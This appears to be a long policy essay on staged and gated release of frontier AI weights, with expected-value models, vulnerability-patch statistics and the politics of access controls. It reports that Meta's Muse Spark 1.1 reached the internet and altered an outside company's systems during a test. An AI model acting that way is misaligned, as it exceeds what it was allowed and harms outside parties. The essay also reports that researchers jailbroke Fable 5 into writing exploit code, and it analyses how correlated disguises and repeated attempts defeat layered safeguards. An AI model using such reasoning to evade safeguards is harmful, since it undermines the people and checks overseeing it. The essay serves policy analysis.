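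Let B₁ be the benefit that open weights would add to gated access in the first year, and B₂ the benefit they would add in all later years. The model is hazardous with probability p, and publishing the weights of a hazardous model causes a loss L. Assume a year of gated use reveals for certain whether the model is hazardous.

- Releasing at once is worth B₁ + B₂ − pL on average.
- Waiting gives up B₁, but the developer then publishes only a harmless model, which is worth (1 − p)B₂ on average.

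Releasing at once is better only if

B₁ > p(L − B₂)

Suppose B₁ is 1, B₂ is 4 and p is 5%. If L is 20, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, so the developer should release at once. If L is 50, it is 0.05 × 46 = 2.3, so the developer should wait. The two choices are equally good when L is 24.

In practice, a year of gated use will miss some hazards. If it identifies a hazardous model with probability r and never raises a false alarm, the right-hand side shrinks to r × p(L − B₂). With L at 50, waiting is worthwhile only if r is above about 43%.

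That seems achievable for hacking, since the provider can see what its users attempt and vetted researchers can report what the model finds. In biology, a hosted model's filters block the requests that would show how dangerous it is, so the developer would have to learn mostly from its own tests and trials with novices. If the developer runs no such tests or trials, it gives up B₁ and may know little more at the end of the year.

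### Four release timetables

| Model | Who had access first | Who had access next | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Anyone, to smaller versions | – | Largest version 264 days after the announcement |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | Anyone, through a hosted service | – | 11 days after the announcement |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI, August 2026) | Vetted security partners | Anyone, through a hosted service from 14 August | About two weeks after hosted access |
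| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | About 50 partners in Project Glasswing | More vetted organisations | None |

GPT-2 is the standard example of a staged release. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. No software patch could prevent that, so the 264 days between releasing the smallest version and the full model could mainly help OpenAI learn how people used the smaller versions.

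The figures for GPT-2 and Kimi K3 come from Commey, who dates K3's announcement to 16 July, a day earlier than Krywko does. Moonshot gave defenders no head start, because attackers could use the hosted service from the first day.

Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for security reasons. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.AI had cause for concern, since its own results show that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, as reported in My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3*.

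Z.AI and Chinese security teams also used its systems to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. At launch, Z.AI had publicly disclosed 53 and was keeping the rest private while it notified the projects. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.AI could still have withheld the weights then, but it published them as planned, as IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) confirms.

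Two weeks was probably too short for most of the repairs. At Commey's baseline rates, a typical defender would have about a 9% chance of finishing in that time, compared with 66% in 264 days. The vetted partners may have started somewhat earlier. Z.AI restricted the most sensitive exploit features to those partners, but it could not enforce that restriction once the weights were public.

Anthropic has used early access on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which let companies that build or maintain essential software use Mythos Preview. By June, ordinary customers could use Fable 5, but Anthropic has not published weights for either model. The partners' head start also depended on how well OpenAI controlled access to GPT-5.5, whose cyber skills had improved by a similar amount that April.

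### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. It gives no total for how many they fixed, but some partners worked quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

The figures for open-source software are more complete. Anthropic scans widely used projects itself, reports flaws to their maintainers and publishes the counts on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), a security site, quotes the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

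| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws between the two dates, but almost 3,500 more were reported to them, so the number still waiting for a patch nearly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

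These counts allow a rough estimate of μ for open-source maintainers. Even if all 532 patches fixed flaws that were already waiting in May, maintainers cleared only 35% of that backlog in five and a half months, a rate of about 1 a year. This is well below Commey's 2.5. If μ is 1, the chance of finishing within a one-year window falls from 70% to 44%.

The true rate at which maintainers write patches may be higher, since Anthropic misses some patches and some of its reports are wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the November count leaves out many duplicates that earlier updates included. But a patch protects users only once they install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure installation.

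Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws already patched, and at the time maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 serious ones reported to them, so it left out the slowest repairs.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust claims it would not document. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings in November and found 217 entries marked as fixed, only 15 of them since September. The ledger and the dashboard evidently count fixes differently, but both show that fixes lag far behind discoveries.

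The backlog is dangerous because other people can find the same flaws. VulnCheck warned of this in June, and Anthropic now says that rediscovery is becoming more common. Anthropic used to give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. For reports sent from January 2027, it will give them 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic has also given maintainers 30 more days to deal with serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline. It will then publish those flaws, and attackers will be able to read about any that are still unpatched without using a model.

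In July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, the US government's own clearing house for flaws that AI finds, which receives reports and coordinates repairs. The Treasury and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, have since launched a tool that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

There are no public figures on the flaws Gold Eagle has found or fixed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the announcement did not say which AI developers would take part or which companies would see the findings. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That help might be more useful than finding more flaws,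 because thousands of known ones are already waiting to be patched.

### Whether early access reaches small maintainers

Critics often object that early access benefits large companies but gives nothing to the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software. Glasswing's first partners were mostly organisations with their own security staff. Companies also patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers do. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

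Small projects have received findings, however. Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, including libass, which displays video subtitles, and DHIS2, which manages health data. Anthropic could scan their code without giving their maintainers access to Mythos. Maintainers of critical projects can also apply for free recurring scans with Anthropic's strongest models, and eligible contributors for six months of free access to Claude. Maintainers of obscure projects may not qualify. The executive order behind Gold Eagle lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those it should help, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), but the government has yet to show that the help reaches them.

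Small maintainers lack time more than anything else. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not write patches fast enough. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers before any outside firm had checked them, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure is weak evidence about the accuracy of the unchecked reports.

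Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. If checking a report takes two hours, those 19 false alarms took him almost a working week.

Shorter deadlines will add to the pressure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, will also move to a 30-day patch deadline in January 2028. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up".

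The objection is therefore wrong about findings but largely right about protection. It is still a weak argument for publishing the weights immediately, because downloading a model gives a volunteer no more time to test and ship a patch. Open weights would let maintainers who were rejected by a vetted programme scan their own code, but attackers could scan it on the same day.

Paying for maintainers' time would help more than extending the one-year window. In the second case above, where defenders need two years and adversaries three months, extending the window indefinitely raises the chance of success by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If extra staff cut the defenders' time to five months, the chance would rise from 11% to 38% with no change to the window. Anthropic has begun to support an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers sort through reports. Publishing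 patch times separately for projects with paid staff and those run by volunteers could show whether such support works.

### Publishing older weights on a schedule

The Manhattan Institute proposes antitrust protection in return for regular releases of independently tested open weights. This would replace indefinite gating with a long delay that users could plan around. American open-weight releases are voluntary and irregular, so a hospital or a start-up cannot count on the next one. The institute says the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Publishing the weights would let competitors collect a model's full reasoning, which Anthropic now hides, but the model would be an older one.

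A longer delay makes a release safer but less able to compete with Chinese models. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to nine months, so a frontier model published after a year would be three to eight months behind the best model free to download. Its marginal risk would be low, but few customers would choose it for its ability. If the laboratory published after three months, the model would be the strongest available for download, which would attract attackers as well as customers.

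Some buyers might accept a weaker American model because they trust it more. In CAISI's 2025 tests, AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on leading American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested. A scheduled release could therefore improve security for people who would otherwise use a less resistant open model, even if the released model were not the most capable overall.

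A model's age is a poor guide to its hazard. Under a one-year schedule, Anthropic would publish the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2027. If open-source maintainers kept patching at their May-to-November pace, nearly 4,000 of the flaws already reported to them would still be unpatched. Anyone who downloaded the model could use it to exploit those flaws and look for the tens of thousands of other possible flaws that nobody has checked.

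A schedule should therefore fix the date of the test and make release depend on the result. Commey recommends tying the end of a defender-first window to concrete milestones, such as tested patches, coverage of important open-source software and support for organisations that could not otherwise ship a fix. Waiting for every patch would keep the weights closed for years, so the evaluators would have to decide in advance which software matters most. They should also test again if a comparable foreign model becomes free to download.

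A laboratory that preferred to keep its models closed might be content for them to fail, because it could then have the antitrust protection without publishing anything. To prevent this, the agreement could require each laboratory to publish its most capable model that passes, even if that model is two years old.

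## Whether several different constraints beat a single rule

A release schedule of this kind would put new gated models on the market alongside older open ones. Compared with one rule for every model, this mixture makes it less likely that all users lose access at once, because a mistake in one place needn't be repeated everywhere. But when several developers hold the same dangerous capability, the chance that one of them releases or leaks it also rises.

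### The case for each arrangement

The best argument for gating every frontier model comes from a philosophy paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In it, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members can each take some action alone. Each member may misjudge the action's value, and the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Publishing weights fits this description well because nobody can reverse it.

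Stout (2026), a critic, reports in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Dean Ball of OpenAI calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. A developer has less time to recover the cost of training a model if customers can soon download one nearly as good for free.

Advocates of opening every model worry more about whoever controls access. They see the permanence of published weights as an advantage because no company or government can cut users off. If every model were open, nobody would have to decide which users deserved the best ones. Tse and colleagues don't want every model opened, but two of the benefits they list support this case: open weights let more people influence how AI is developed and governed, and they make users less dependent on a single point of failure.

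Stout wants governments to preserve a mixture of gated and open models. Gated developers would police their own APIs, since they can see sign-ups, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator could. Open models would provide cheap protection, such as phishing detection and log review, for billions of devices that a $200-a-month subscription will never cover. Stout also doubts that free models stop investment. Linux is free and reproduces many functions of Windows and macOS, yet it became the basis of Android and much of the cloud industry, where companies earn money from other products.

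Stout's argument works best for routine defensive tasks, which a model can do without being unusually dangerous. It does not show that mixing open and gated models is safe when an open model has the same dangerous capability as a gated one.

### Several layers on one model

Suppose a gated model has three safeguards that each stop 80% of harmful attempts, and that they fail independently. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past all three:

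0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

This calculation is an illustration with invented inputs, as are the others below, and none is a published result.

Developers of gated models stack safeguards this way. GPT-5.6 combines refusal training with classifiers that check each answer as the model writes it, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). In higher-risk cases, generation can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account.

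Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gives its classifiers a wide safety margin by deliberately setting them to block many requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets just past the limit will therefore see mostly harmless answers, and needs a much better jailbreak to reach the dangerous ones.

Real safeguards are not fully independent. If a classifier's flag prompts OpenAI to review an account, a disguise that gets past the classifier may also prevent the review. Suppose each of three safeguards stops 80% of attempts overall, but 5% of attempts use a disguise that defeats all three. If the safeguards fail independently on the other attempts, about 5.4% of all attempts get through, nearly seven times the 0.8% that would if the safeguards were fully independent.

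Attackers can also try again. With a 0.8% chance of success per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer suspends the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 8%. Judging suspension only by its own success rate therefore understates its value, because it also limits how often an attacker can test the other layers.

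Each safeguard also adds false alarms. Three safeguards that each wrongly block 1% of honest requests would together block about 3%, and defenders whose work resembles an attack would be blocked more often.

Stacking can do little for an open-weight model, which usually keeps only the trained refusals.

### The same capability in several hands

Now suppose five developers each hold an equivalent dangerous model, and each has a 0.95 chance of containing it for a year. The chance that all five succeed is

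0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If five developers hold equivalent models and each has an independent 5% chance of a security failure, the chance that at least one fails is 23%. Giving them different security systems does not help, because an attacker needs only one copy. If the five systems always failed together, the chance of a leak would be just 5%. Shared weaknesses therefore make at least one leak less likely when different developers hold equivalent models, even though they make harm more likely when several layers protect one model. However, a leak caused by a shared weakness would be larger.

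The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined an island where each citizen builds one section of the sea wall. Protection is a "weakest-link" good there because the lowest section determines how well the wall protects everyone. For a "best-shot" good, only the greatest single effort counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at an incoming missile and one hit is enough. Containing a capability is a weakest-link good, and keeping it available is a best-shot good, since users need only one working supplier.

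Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall less far short of the ideal for weakest-link goods, such as a sea wall around an island, because each person's own section matters to the whole. This is less reassuring for AI because a developer that profits from publishing weights may bear little of the resulting damage, whereas every islander suffers in a flood. Islanders also gain nothing by building higher than the lowest section. Similarly, once one developer publishes a capability, its competitors get little protection from the money they spend containing theirs.

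The unilateralist's curse makes a leak more likely as the number of developers grows, even when they all mean well. Suppose publishing a capability would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates the value with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would publish by mistake 16% of the time, but with five developers working independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%.

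Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that members of such a group defer to the group's judgement to some extent. In the example, the five developers could bring the chance back down to 16% if each published only when its estimate was above about 0.83. If publishing were in fact beneficial, with a true value of +1, at least one of the five would still publish about 98% of the time under this stricter standard.

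The example assumes that developers make separate, honest mistakes. Developers that rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse but makes a shared misjudgement more likely. Some developers will publish because it is profitable, even if they have a better estimate of the harm.

The curse also applies to shutdowns. If any one of several officials can shut a model down, the most pessimistic official decides, and users may lose a model that most of the officials consider safe.

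### What variety protects

Variety is much more useful for keeping models available. If each of three suppliers has a 0.1 chance of being unavailable when a hospital needs it, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three are unavailable is 0.1³, or 0.001. But if a single government order or a fault in a shared data centre can stop all three, the chance of losing them all can be close to the chance of losing one.

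Users can also make worse decisions when they all depend on one model, even if it never goes offline. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) mathematically models companies that hire from the same group of applicants. Each company can rank the applicants with its own evaluators or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Each may do better by choosing the algorithm, yet the companies can hire weaker applicants overall when they all use it, because the shared ranking repeats its mistakes while separate evaluators provide new information.

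Something similar can happen when people look for software flaws. Suppose one model finds 80% of the flaws in a program and another finds 70%. Two reviewers who both use the better model and get the same results miss 20%. If one switches to the weaker model, and its misses are independent of the better model's, together they miss only 6%. But models from different companies can miss similar flaws, and two models fine-tuned from the same open weights probably have more misses in common. A buyer should therefore compare the models' mistakes before paying for a second one.

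### Weighing leaks against lost access

More suppliers reduce the chance of losing access but increase the chance of a leak. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome is. Let L be the loss to society if the capability leaks and C the loss if users are cut off from it. With the probabilities above, the expected losses are:

- one gated supplier: 0.05L + 0.1C
- three gated suppliers: (1 − 0.95³)L + 0.1³C ≈ 0.143L + 0.001C
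- an open model that is always available: L

Three gated suppliers are better than one when 0.0926L is less than 0.099C, that is, when L is less than about 1.07C. The open model is better than one gated supplier when 0.95L is less than 0.1C, that is, when L is less than about 0.105C. The second limit is about a tenth of the first because publication makes the leak certain. It stays the same if gated suppliers also offer equivalent models.

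The limits change a great deal with the inputs:

| Inputs | Three gated suppliers beat one if L/C is below | An open model beats one gated supplier if L/C is below |
|---|---|---|
| Containment 0.95, unavailability 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.105 |
| Containment raised to 0.99 | 5.03 | 0.101 |
| Containment lowered to 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.125 |
| Unavailability lowered to 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Half of each supplier's unavailability comes from a shared cause | 0.54 | 0.105 |

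Better security makes it much safer to have several gated suppliers, while it barely affects the case for an open model.

Most of the gain in availability comes from the second supplier. A second is worth adding when L is less than about 1.89 times C, but a third is worth adding only when L is less than about 0.20 times C. Two suppliers are therefore better than one or three for a capability whose leak would do half as much harm as losing access to it.

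If users already have three gated suppliers that fail independently, opening an equivalent model is worthwhile only when L is less than about 0.0012 times C, because users almost never lose access to all three at once. If half of each supplier's unavailability has a shared cause, such as a government order, the limit rises to about 0.058 times C, roughly 50 times as high. The case for open weights as a reserve therefore depends heavily on whether one authority can cut off every supplier at once.

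The reserve can be less capable than the gated models. Suppose an open model lacks the dangerous capability but can do 80% of the work users need. Together with one gated supplier, it gives an expected loss of 0.05L + 0.02C. This is lower than the expected loss with three gated suppliers whenever L is more than about 0.21 times C, and the open model adds nothing to the chance of a leak. A mixture is therefore safest when the open models are the less dangerous ones. If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, most of L has already been incurred, and opening another adds much less expected loss than the formulas suggest.

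All these calculations assume that a leak does the same damage whoever causes it. Stolen weights that the thief keeps secret may do less harm than publicly released weights. If so, the comparison with an open model makes open weights look better than they should.

### The withdrawals of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly a gated model can become unavailable.

| Date | What happened |
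|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on early government access to frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them from everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners |
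| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 8 July | News that the department has cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release |

The controls lasted 18 days. They applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore cut off every customer from the affected models, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its other models stayed available. About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before the controls ended, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

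The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If those results hold, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this capability from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government did not describe its security concern in detail in its letter to the company.

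The dispute was also about how to judge layered safeguards. Some narrow jailbreaks are inevitable, so a government that withdraws a model whenever it finds one would leave very few on the market. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much capability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
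- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first. A scale like this would give a government something to cite besides the existence of a jailbreak, although the companies whose models would be rated on it are helping to draft it.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

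The restriction on GPT-5.6 was milder, because OpenAI's earlier models remained available and customers did not yet rely on the new one. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of partners at about 20. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with officials. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the administration would approve customers case by case, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026). Altman also objected publicly to "the government picking the customers" (*OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, The Straits Times). His remark fits the report of case-by-case approval better than it fits OpenAI's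 announcement.

### Where the users went

The best public evidence on where users went comes from OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an essay on a personal website, gives each developer's share of weekly traffic.

| Developer | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| Z.AI | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
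| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |

The figures don't establish the essay's conclusion that Z.AI took most of the share Anthropic lost. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and a cheap, capable new model would have attracted users anyway. MiniMax lost more share than Anthropic, although no order affected it. Anthropic's share had been 19.1% in the week before Fable 5 came out, so about half of its later fall only reversed the gain from the launch. The essay's figure of zero for Z.AI is also too low, since its daily figures show an older GLM model with roughly 1.5% of traffic.

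Longer trends can mislead in the same way. Dawn reports that the combined OpenRouter share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. According to the essay's figures, the share had already reached 33% in the first week of June, before the order, and fell to about 29% by the end of the month.

Some experts nevertheless told Reuters that the restrictions had increased demand for GLM-5.2, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, told Dawn that large businesses no longer buy from only one developer. The traffic figures are consistent with some customers switching, but most of Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter stayed with its other models, and its total there fell by only about 5% between the two weeks in the table.

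June was a fairly gentle test, because few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been available. An order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would do more damage. The two restrictions also came from the same government within two weeks, so a customer that had bought from both Anthropic and OpenAI to protect itself would still have been vulnerable to a single decision in Washington.

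### Concentration of power

Gated access gives the developer power over its users, and gives the developer's government power over both. Counting outages understates this power, because users or the developer may give in to a threat that nobody carries out.

Developers can use this power without being ordered to. The day after Fable 5 came out, Fortune (2026) reported complaints from AI researchers about limits on what the model would do for them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an "under the table fashion". Some of the critics were safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic.

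Governments can also decide which foreigners get access. In the spring of 2026, the White House blocked Anthropic's proposal to expand the Glasswing programme from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power, according to Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access to Mythos but could not compel an American company to provide it. Neither could the Singaporean minister who told parliament not to assume that the country would always get early access to frontier models.

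*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds the secrecy of the American system more troubling than tiered access itself. The June executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government a preview of models that meet a classified threshold, which outsiders cannot see or challenge. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, gives officials access to models under published legal powers. RUSI also warns of capture, since a company that values its status as a trusted government partner may find a voluntary request hard to refuse, especially if it negotiates alone.

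Proponents of restriction can reply that the purpose of gated access is to let someone withdraw it. If Fable 5 really had been helping people attack power stations, the ability to withdraw it within hours would have been very valuable. On this view, the remedy for arbitrary decisions is a better procedure. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if they use a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Such a process would protect Anthropic's American customers better than its foreign ones, who have no vote in the country that makes the rules.

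Gating only the frontier models also limits the power of the companies that control access, as long as users can turn to open-weight models instead. A government ban on open weights would remove that alternative and give a small group of American companies what Stout calls a "legally protected moat". Competition among those companies would restrain prices but could not protect customers from an order that applied to every company.

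Open weights reduce this dependence but don't end it. Yadav points out that a buyer still can't rule out hidden faults, and calls it a choice between two kinds of dependency. A country that relies on Chinese models also needs Chinese developers to keep publishing new ones. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told Dawn that China, too, would not want models as capable as Mythos to be open. China's proposed export ban and DeepSeek's new policy on downloads suggest he was right.

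Even so, a country can keep using the weights it has already downloaded. Criminals can use them too, but for most public services this is a smaller problem than it appears, because the reserve model does not need the most dangerous capabilities.

Yadav advises countries to preserve exit options, meaning the practical ability to leave a supplier, instead of choosing permanently between American and Chinese models. This requires the weights, the means to run them, software that works with more than one model, and staff who can make the change. A government could test its exit option by moving a few services to a reserve model for a week and recording what stops working.

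## Enforcing an access policy across companies and borders

An exit option helps a country cope with other governments' decisions. But a government that wants to prevent the publication of a hazardous model has trouble enforcing its own decision, because its laws reach only some of the people who could publish, host or run the model.

### What a government can reach

| Point of control | What it stops | What escapes |
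|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Publication by companies under the country's laws | Foreign developers; thieves who already have the weights |
| Hosting platforms | Easy downloads from well-known sites | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks and renamed copies |
| Cloud providers | Use of large models on rented chips at home | Small models, private hardware and foreign clouds |
| Public buyers | Use in government systems and by contractors | Most private companies, and all attackers |
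| Exports | Transfers of chips and unpublished weights | Weights already public; models from abroad |

Only controls on the developer can prevent a model's publication. The others limit what people do with a model once it is public, and people disagree about how well they work. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban on published weights would work better than critics expect. Most people download models from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. He accepts that this law is hard to enforce against hosts and customers abroad. The reporter Tony Peng, whom he quotes, thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

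An access policy is much easier to enforce for a large model than for a small one. Most criminal groups would have to rent the chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3, and a cloud company that knew what they were running could refuse. A small model can run on a personal computer, where no cloud company can see it. Banning a small model from the main platforms would still add a step for opportunistic attackers, but most of the burden would fall on honest users.

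Rules for government buyers mainly address dependence and hidden faults. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Their chairmen want to keep these models out of federal systems and federal contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to replace.

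A model is harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Anysphere, for example, built a model for its Cursor programming tool on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. The Trump administration has discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

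Neither disclosure nor an American purchasing ban would stop an attacker. The House Homeland Security Committee describes, for example, breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

### The American dispute after Kimi K3

Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of the best American models in July 2026, and the argument over open weights quickly reached Washington. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were both wary of open weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

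Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published an open letter against restrictions. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the full text. OpenAI and Google had signed by then, as had Amazon, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike, but Anthropic had not.

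Most of the major technology companies that signed the letter have a business interest in open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The article also cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on specific Chinese models to a blanket ban. The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter.

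Anthropic set out its own position on 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his main fears. An authoritarian government could use a powerful model for war or repression without publishing it, and people who plan cyber or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for three other measures:

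- tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China
- action against industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed

This statement does not necessarily contradict the Times report. Chip controls and mandatory tests would hold back some Chinese open models without banning the whole category. They would also help Anthropic commercially, whatever its reasons for supporting them.

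### Testing open models like closed ones

The letter's signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and because many outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model. They add that closed models can also fail or leak, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want evaluation, with protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

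Amodei agrees with supporters of open weights about competition and customers' control over their data, but doubts that broad access always helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

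Both sides accept testing but disagree about whether a bad result should stop a release before anyone has been harmed. The signatories' approach of waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a model that is slightly better than free tools at finding software flaws. But for a model that could help start a pandemic, the first demonstrated harm might be the pandemic.

MacCarthy argues for testing both open-weight and closed models. He points to Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet and altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and he sees no sense in letting it skip the tests that version 1.1 would face.

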